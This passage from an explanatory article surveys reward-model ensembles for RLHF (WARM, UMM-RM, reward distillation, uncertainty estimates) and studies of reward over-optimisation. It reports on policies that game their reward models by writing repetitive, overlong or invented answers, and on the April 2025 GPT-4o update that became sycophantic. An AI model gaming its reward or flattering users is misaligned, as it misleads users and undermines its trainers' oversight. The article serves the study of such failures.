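| 0.1 | 1.97 | −0.39 | −28.1 |

The effective reward is higher for Y than for X only when $\beta$ is above about 6.4. In the last row, the variance penalty gives Y a score of −28, although no member scored it below −0.5. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but still recommend the variance penalty as the default, because ensembles usually have too few members to estimate the later terms. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% of the true value.

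The formula doesn't determine how cautious to be. Hahami and colleagues' Bayesian version of the argument has no opponent and gives $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which rises when ensemble members disagree. For Y with $\beta = 1$, it is 3.38, compared with 0.57 for the cautious version. Choosing the cautious version means deciding to guard against overrated responses.

The paper also uses the same $\beta$ for the opponent and for the policy's KL penalty, mainly for simplicity. With the *DeepSeekMath* run's value of 0.04, the effective reward of three members would be within 0.05 of their minimum. A developer who wants a less cautious reward would need a separate constant for the opponent. Like the minimum, the effective reward needs aligned scores. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test the recommended coefficient by training a policy.

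### Cheaper ensembles

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that an ensemble of four reward models, each with 1.1 billion parameters, took about four times as long to train and to score responses as a single reward model.

Ahmed and colleagues use fewer resources by sharing most of the network. They keep one language model and give it three output layers, called *heads*. Each head computes its own weighted sum of the same hidden state, and the reward is the lowest of the three scores. In their experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shared model worked about as well as three separate reward models. It also needed only one pass through the preference data, while they trained the separate models for three passes.

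Taking the minimum is essential here because the average of three weighted sums of the same hidden state is another weighted sum, so averaging the heads would give one ordinary reward model. The heads also share any mistake that comes from the hidden state. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work on summarisation in which disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to their errors.

Fu and Xue's method, UMM-RM, creates variety within one network and then removes the extra parts. Each layer of a language model normally contains one feed-forward network. UMM-RM starts with eight copies of it, called *experts*. One expert processes every token with a fixed weight of 0.75. A small router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token, and these share the remaining weight of 0.25. Training on preference pairs makes the experts differ.

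The method then merges the experts in each layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The always-active expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and the other weights come from a short training run on 1,000 preference pairs. The merged reward model is as fast as an ordinary one, though it takes about twice as long to train.

The evidence that UMM-RM improves on an ensemble is mixed. Fu and Xue trained policies with different reward models and used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to compare the policies' answers. With six active experts, UMM-RM's policy won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained on the mean of four reward models, and lost 17.6%. With four active experts, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The rest were ties.

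The reward models in these tests were also weak. On pairs labelled for helpfulness, the ordinary reward model matched the annotators' choices 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The mean ensemble reached 55.0%, and UMM-RM with six active experts reached 57.6%.

### Averaging the weights

WARM, which stands for weight-averaged reward models, trains several complete reward models and averages their parameters into one:

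$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the full set of parameters of reward model $i$. Scoring a response then costs no more than with a single reward model.

Averaging parameters works for networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model because they stay similar enough, but it usually fails for networks trained from scratch. WARM therefore can't combine reward models with different pretraining seeds or base models. Its members differ in the order of their training data, their learning rate, their dropout rate (how often training randomly switches off parts of the network), and the stage of supervised fine-tuning they start from. In Ramé and colleagues' tests on summaries, the averaged model's accuracy was at least as high as the average accuracy of its members.

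When the members' parameters are close, the averaged network's score is roughly the mean of their scores. The two methods differ more when labels are wrong. After swapping 25% of the training labels, Ramé and colleagues found that the averaged network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the mean ensemble. It was also more accurate on summaries from new models, but by less than a percentage point for the two reward models they plot.

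They explain this with a simplified two-layer network and an unlimited number of ensemble members. If a fraction $p$ of the training runs learn to use some feature of the text, that feature gets a weight proportional to $p$ in the mean ensemble and $p^2$ in WARM's averaged network. If 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn an accidental pattern, the mean ensemble weights the feature 4.5 times as heavily as the pattern, and WARM weights it about 20 times as heavily. But a bias that every run learns, such as a preference for length, keeps its full weight.

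In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training pairs, so the result shows better agreement with that model, not with people. To save computation, the researchers tested the mean ensemble with only two members. WARM with two members still did better than this ensemble when the researchers checked both with a larger reward model.

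WARM produces only one score, so a developer can't measure how much the members disagree, take the minimum of their scores, or penalize the variance among them.

Google used weight-averaged reward models (WARM) to train its open Gemma 3 models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists these models, trained on human feedback, as one source of reward, along with running code and maths problems with known answers. The report includes no comparison with an ordinary reward model, so it doesn't show whether WARM improved Gemma 3.

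### From an ensemble to preference pairs

An ensemble can also prepare data for DPO, most simply by labeling pairs, but the label depends on the rule for combining scores. In the worked example, the chosen response is Y under the mean and X under the minimum, so the two rules would lead DPO to train the policy in opposite directions.

Developers can keep some of the disagreement by using a *soft label*, which is a probability instead of a single choice. The three members give Y an 88%, 80% and 8% chance of beating X, so the average is $q = 0.59$. Writing $m$ for the policy's margin in favour of Y, the DPO loss becomes

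$$-\,q \log \sigma(m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-m).$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = q$, which happens at $m = 0.36$. With an ordinary label for Y, the best margin would be infinite. Label smoothing, an older method, also gives a finite margin, but it softens every label by the same amount, whether the pair is close or obvious.

Another option is to drop pairs on which the members disagree. Suppose three members each label a pair correctly 75% of the time, independently. A majority vote on every pair is right 84% of the time. Keeping only unanimous pairs raises this to 96% but leaves 44% of the data. Real members make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Dropping pairs also tends to remove close comparisons and questions on which people's values differ.

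Correcting doubtful pairs may waste less data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps most pairs at full weight and mainly corrects those most likely to be mislabeled. With 30% of labels flipped at random, its policy had a 55.1% win rate against a policy trained with DPO on the original labels, compared with 34.5% for ordinary DPO on the flipped labels. A reward model judged the answers. Random flips are probably easier to detect than a bias that annotators share.

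### Distilling reward models into the policy

Fisch and colleagues use the reward model's scores themselves. They start from DPO's tendency to widen the margin without limit. They show that when each response appears in only one pair, a policy can come arbitrarily close to DPO's minimum loss while giving almost no probability to any chosen response. In a toy model that only counts words, DPO moves probability towards text that repeats whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

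Their alternative is *reward distillation*, which trains the policy to reproduce the difference between two reward-model scores. With $h$ again standing for the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta h\big)^2.$$

If the reward model scores the responses 1.2 and 0.4 and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is $h = 8$, and training would narrow any gap above 8. IPO is the special case in which every pair has the same target. The arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores cancels, as in the Bradley–Terry loss.

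The method needs no sampling from the policy during training. Developers can score all the responses once in advance, with a reward model larger than the policy, and can use unlabelled pairs. Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy matches the optimal one from reinforcement learning with that reward if the pairs cover every possible response and the loss reaches its minimum, but real data cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

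To guard against a bad reward model, they extend the method to an ensemble. The aim is the policy with the best result under its least favourable member:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{i}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}],$$

where the policy writes $y$ and the starting model writes $y_{\text{ref}}$. Subtracting the starting model's score aligns the members. The minimum here applies to each member's average over all prompts, so one very low score matters much less than it does when taking the minimum for each response.

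For a finite list of reward models, the solution need not be the optimal policy for any member. The paper states that it always is, and that the member is the one whose optimal policy is closest to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, and one member scores the first response 1 point higher while the other scores the second 1 point higher. Any shift from 50–50 raises the average score under one member and lowers it under the other, so the most cautious policy is to stay at 50–50. With $\beta = 1$, the two members' optimal policies are 73–27 and 27–73. The paper's proof would work if the list also included every weighted average of its members.

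The loss used in training is

$$\min_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i) + \gamma\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta].$$

In each batch, the method trains the policy towards whichever ensemble member the policy already matches best. The second term penalises the policy for no longer giving responses the starting model often gave. The method may be useful, but it doesn't directly optimise the result under the least favourable member.

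Fisch and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled the data with a separate reward model, whose preferences they treated as the truth. To create a misleading link between length and quality, they then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The ensemble had five members, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.

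When longer summaries won half the pairs or fewer, distilling either one reward model or an ensemble significantly outperformed DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. The policy often matched a reward model in the ensemble whose length bias was opposite to that of the policy's training data. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best.

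The researchers knew that length was the problem, so they could build an ensemble whose reward models differed in how they scored length. A developer who doesn't know which bias the data contain can't do this. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, to which the researchers had added no bias, an AI judge preferred the ensemble-trained policy to the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distilling one reward model and 64.2% for DPO. Most of the small improvement over DPO therefore came from distillation, not from using several reward models.

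### An ensemble is not a sum of objectives

Developers also combine reward models that measure different things, such as helpfulness and safety. They can average the scores as they would in an ensemble. Disagreement between ensemble members means that at least one is wrong, but a helpfulness score and a safety score may disagree even when both are right, so the developer has to decide how much each should count.

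*Rewarded soups* (2023) postpones that decision. It trains a separate policy on each reward, then averages the policies' parameters in whatever proportions the user prefers. WARM also averages parameters, but here the proportions reflect how much the user values each goal.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update made the model noticeably more flattering and too ready to agree with users, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

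OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an example shows how they matter. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and the thumbs-up reward scores it 1.5 points above. If the thumbs-up reward has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer wins whenever $w$ is above 0.4. Five reward models trained on thumbs-up data would predict users' ratings more reliably but wouldn't change that threshold.

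## Do ensembles stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward?

Ensembles reduce the problem but don't remove it. During training, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. The score and the true quality usually rise together at first, but later the score may keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

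### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model, the *gold* model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

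The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the main policy had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as the preferred one.

With both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. The gain in gold score closely followed

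$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$ and has height $a^2/(4b)$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so this peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Halving $b$ would double both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs.

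Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies and more labels both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but going through the same labels four times didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because it didn't raise the gold score reached at a given divergence. This last result may depend on the training settings.

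Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. A response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ then has an expected gold score of

$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, a proxy score of 4 means an expected gold score of 2. The proxy overstates the improvement, but a higher proxy score still means a better response on average. The gold score can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example if they grow as the policy writes less familiar text.

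Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

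### What a gold model can't show

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a gold model with one fixed set of preferences labelled every pair consistently, whereas people disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier choices.

The gold model is also a trained reward model, and it makes mistakes. If the policy finds responses that the gold model overrates, they count as improvements in the experiment. The policy is more likely to find such responses when the proxies share the gold model's mistakes, and here all the models came from the GPT-3 family. If the gold model has learned to favour long answers, for example, a policy can appear to improve by writing longer ones. These experiments therefore measure how well a small reward model stands in for a larger one during optimisation. People might judge that quality falls earlier than the gold model's scores indicate.

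A larger gold model has the same limitation, because it still supplies the labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The paper proposed a scaling law for the effect of optimising against a reward model trained on limited preference data, and the law explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

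### Five small reward models against one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a similar setup with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model had 7 billion and was trained on human preferences. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different seeds. To imitate human disagreement, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in some runs and 35% in others.

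In the best-of-n experiments, the policy generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models and clean labels, all three combining rules raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model. With 25% of the labels flipped, the gain was about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean showed some when the labels were noisy.

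The percentages may overstate the effect because they depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale. Win rates don't have this problem. With 44-million-parameter models and noisy labels, the response chosen using the variance penalty had a higher gold score than a single model's choice 58.2% of the time. The figures for the mean and the minimum were 57.8% and 58.3%, so the three rules performed almost equally on this measure.

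The researchers ran reinforcement learning with PPO for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy enough to lower its final score significantly. The ensemble-trained policies remained stable in a longer run of 10,000 steps with the 0.01 penalty.

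The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. These are the win rates against single reward models of the same size, with 25% of the labels flipped in every run.

| Size of each reward model | Optimisation | Mean | Variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

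With the smallest models, a policy trained on the ensemble's mean score was hardly better than one trained on a single member's score. If one member greatly overrates a response, the mean rises too, and the policy can learn to exploit that member. Consistent with this, in the 44-million-parameter runs with noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on the mean. With a variance penalty, it grew to only about 1.2 times its starting level.

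In sample answers, over-optimisation showed up as repetition. A policy trained with PPO on a single reward model correctly named the closest airport to Seattle, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The ensemble-trained policies gave shorter answers with much less repetition, but they still invented facts, such as placing the airport 70 miles east of the city.

Ordinary validation didn't identify which individual reward models were safe to use. Optimising against the model with the highest validation loss didn't lead to over-optimisation, while optimising against some with lower losses did. Increasing the ensemble from three reward models to four made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

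These results are encouraging, but the setup suits ensembles because random label flips don't consistently favour any kind of response. Human annotators, by contrast, can share a bias.

### Different pretraining seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion. They studied three tasks, which were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article. They used data from human annotators for two of the three.

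The researchers pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task. This gave them 25 reward models for every task and size, so they could separate the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the fine-tuning seed.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on the dialogue task averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 new responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, in both the dialogue and Reddit tasks and at every size.

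Reward models with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate the same responses. When one of them was used to pick the best of several responses, the others from that seed also scored the winner highly, while models from other seeds scored it significantly lower. This gap remained at 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

This finding affects a common check for over-optimisation, in which developers train two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, then use one as the reward and the other to measure progress. Eisenstein and colleagues note that an earlier experiment of this kind may have understated over-optimisation, because both its reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data.

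They then built ensembles of five reward models. To make scores comparable between members, they added a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair near zero. They tried combining the members' scores with the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation, and the minimum, and found that the minimum worked worst. They judged the policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data. Because its errors might match the members' errors, they also used a separate language model, PaLM 2.

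Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked best, followed by ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, then single reward models. Fu and Xue cite a related result for ensembles that use fewer resources, where members with their own LoRA adapters (small sets of weights added throughout the network) resisted exploitation better than members that differed only in their output layer.

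Even in the most varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones. The dialogue policy overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every member gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user.

### Why averaging leaves shared errors

Averaging $k$ members divides the variance of their separate errors by $k$ but leaves their shared error unchanged, as the formula for correlated errors showed. If the shared error has variance 1 and each member's separate error has variance 4, a single model's error variance is 5. Averaging five members reduces it to 1.8, but no number of members brings it below 1.

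Adding members can make a bad choice more likely when the members share a bias. Suppose every member overrates answers with bullet points by 1 point, and a bulleted answer is half a point worse than a plain one. On average, the members score the bulleted answer half a point higher. Each member also has an independent, normally distributed error on each answer, with a standard deviation of 2. A single member picks the worse answer 57% of the time, the average of five picks it 65% of the time, and the average of twenty picks it 79% of the time. Averaging shrinks the random errors, which sometimes offset the bias, but leaves the bias unchanged.

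Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance doesn't help when every member of the ensemble makes the same error. If every member scores a response one point too high, the minimum is also one point too high and the variance is unchanged.

### What has to come from outside the ensemble

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Write member $j$'s score as $r_j = q + e_j$, where $q$ is the true quality and $e_j$ is the error. For any function $h$ of the prompt and response,

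$$r_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

So the same scores could come from quality $q$ with errors $e_j$, or from quality $q + h$ with errors $e_j - h$. If every member gives bulleted answers high scores, those scores can't show whether the answers are good or the members share a bias.

They also bound how much selection can exploit the remaining error. Suppose the system picks the highest-scoring of $K$ responses, and the ensemble's average error has variance $v$ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Leaving aside any error that is constant across a prompt's responses, the expected overrating of the chosen response is at most $\sqrt{2v \log K}$. With the variances from the example above, the limits are:

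| Members | Error variance | Limit, best of 16 | Limit, best of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

On average, the chosen response is worse than the best available one by at most twice the limit, and the actual loss can be much smaller. These bounds apply to picking from a set of candidates. The paper doesn't extend them to reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps changing.

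Measuring the errors that ensemble members share requires outside evidence of quality, such as human judgments, an answer checker or a separate evaluator. Noise in that evidence looks like shared error because it shifts every member's measured error at once. Two outside sources solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. Multiplying the errors measured against one source by those measured against the other, then averaging the products, cancels the sources' noise.

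Suitable reward models for an ensemble may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model must therefore have been a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts, where developers most need reward models.

The paper also estimates how much error real evaluators share. A panel of four reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent evaluators would, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.56. The researchers measured these errors against another reward model, whose own noise would make the correlation look too high.

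In another test, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 maths problems, and five evaluators scored them to choose one. At least one solution was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing by the mean score selected a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and the variance penalty, and 7.5% for the single evaluator that had looked best beforehand. No other rule was reliably better or worse than the mean. On average, using five evaluators selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single evaluator, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

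Ensembling reduced how much the evaluators overrated the chosen solution. It also improved the choice, but less clearly. The small language model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so these results may not apply to a stronger policy.

### Does disagreement show where the errors are?

The variance penalty relies on members disagreeing more about responses they score wrongly. In the model with shared and separate errors, the expected variance between members depends only on the separate errors. Disagreement can therefore reveal when one member overrates a response, but not when a shared error makes them all overrate it.

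Early evidence was discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used disagreement among an ensemble's members to choose which pairs people should label next. Afrin and Shihab report that this did no better than choosing pairs at random, and that the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because all the members came from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results fit that explanation.

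*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four newer ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty:

- several small output networks on top of one language model;
- several LoRA adapters;
- a DPO-trained policy that switches off random parts of its final hidden state and compares the resulting implicit rewards;
- a single linear output layer with a probability distribution over its weights.

Each method gives every response a score and a range around it. The researchers called a prediction confident if the ranges of the two responses in a pair didn't overlap. Their main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes.

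The linear layer did best in most settings, but it did worse than the small output networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

The predicted probabilities were reasonably accurate on average, with calibration errors below 10 percentage points. But all the tests used existing benchmark pairs, and none included responses from a policy trained against the reward model, where a developer most needs a warning.

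### One reward model with a range of scores

Running several reward models during training takes a lot of compute. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a single model that predicts several quantiles of a response's rating, such as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They use the median as the reward, and adjust the width of the predicted range until it contains the true rating for about 90% of held-out examples. The method therefore needs ratings of individual responses, not just preference pairs.

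GRPO then gives less weight to responses with wide ranges. The method converts each range into a noise variance $\nu_i$ and subtracts the average noise variance from the group's reward variance to estimate the real variance $s^2$. The new advantage is

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \nu_i}\cdot\frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

To illustrate the problem, the paper uses a request for a brief tip. A good short answer scores 8, while a long, repetitive one scores 20. The mean score of the four responses is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66.

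Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others. The long answer's advantage then falls to about +0.40, a clear improvement. But the short answer's advantage also falls, to about −0.22, because the formula still subtracts the ordinary mean, which the long answer has pulled up. Training would still make the good answer less likely.

Pan and colleagues tested how well the model predicted ratings on the half of the test data where it was most certain. On HelpSteer, it explained 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with 40% for an ensemble. On UltraFeedback, it explained 79%, compared with 63% for an ensemble. They claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report no results from training a policy with it.

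The approach can also miss the errors that matter most. The held-out ratings come from the same distribution as the training data, so the ranges may be too narrow for the unusual responses that a policy produces late in training. If raters favour long answers, the model can predict their ratings accurately and confidently, so the ranges may not reveal this bias.

### Can a cautious start make exploitation worse?

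In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report more exploitation from policies that begin closer to a trusted model, although it seems natural to expect less. They trained Qwen3 14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting model. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on the mean of three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each. They measured true performance by accuracy on school maths problems.

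The measure of exploitation divides the ensemble's score and accuracy by their initial values, then adds up the periods when the score had grown more than accuracy. It rose from 31.1 at $\beta = 0.31$ to 43.0 at $\beta = 1$ and 145.8 at $\beta = 2.38$. Disagreement between the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09.

This is weak evidence. The experiment used only three values of $\beta$, with no reported repeat runs, and three random results would come out in increasing order one time in six. For most of training, the gap had the opposite sign from the one exploitation would produce. In the $\beta = 0.31$ run it reached about −3 million, which suggests division by a number very close to zero. The strength of the KL penalty during reinforcement learning also depended on $\beta$, so the cautious start wasn't the only difference between the runs.

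The paper also contains evidence against Sahoo and colleagues' explanation, which is that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied and so leaves the reward models less certain about them. The policies' entropy, a measure of how varied their output is, was almost the same at all three values of $\beta$, and the derivation in the appendix shows entropy increasing with $\beta$. It is still reasonable not to rely on a high $\beta$ for protection during later training, but this experiment doesn't establish that a high $\beta$ does harm.

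### A larger reward model or new labels?

A developer could instead use the resources for an ensemble to train one larger reward model or collect more labels, and Gao and colleagues found that both reduce over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ensembles brought further gains at every reward-model size and amount of data tested. The researchers argue that ensembles need relatively little compute, because fine-tuning one pretrained model five times takes far less than pretraining a larger one.

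That argument is strongest when no larger pretrained model is available. Developers can now often download one, so the main extra compute goes into running it, and running five reward models takes extra compute too. The paper's win rates compare each ensemble with single models the same size as its members, so they don't show whether one model five times larger would do better. Varying the pretraining seed, which worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues, removes most of the saving unless suitable base models already exist.

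New labels can correct errors that all the members share, unless the annotators make the same errors. They are most useful on the policy's recent responses, where exploitation shows up. Beam's developers, whose first run collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, collected new human judgments every two weeks. The experiments with five-member ensembles used a fixed set of labels, and the researchers leave open whether ensembles would help as much if developers regularly retrained the reward models on new labels.
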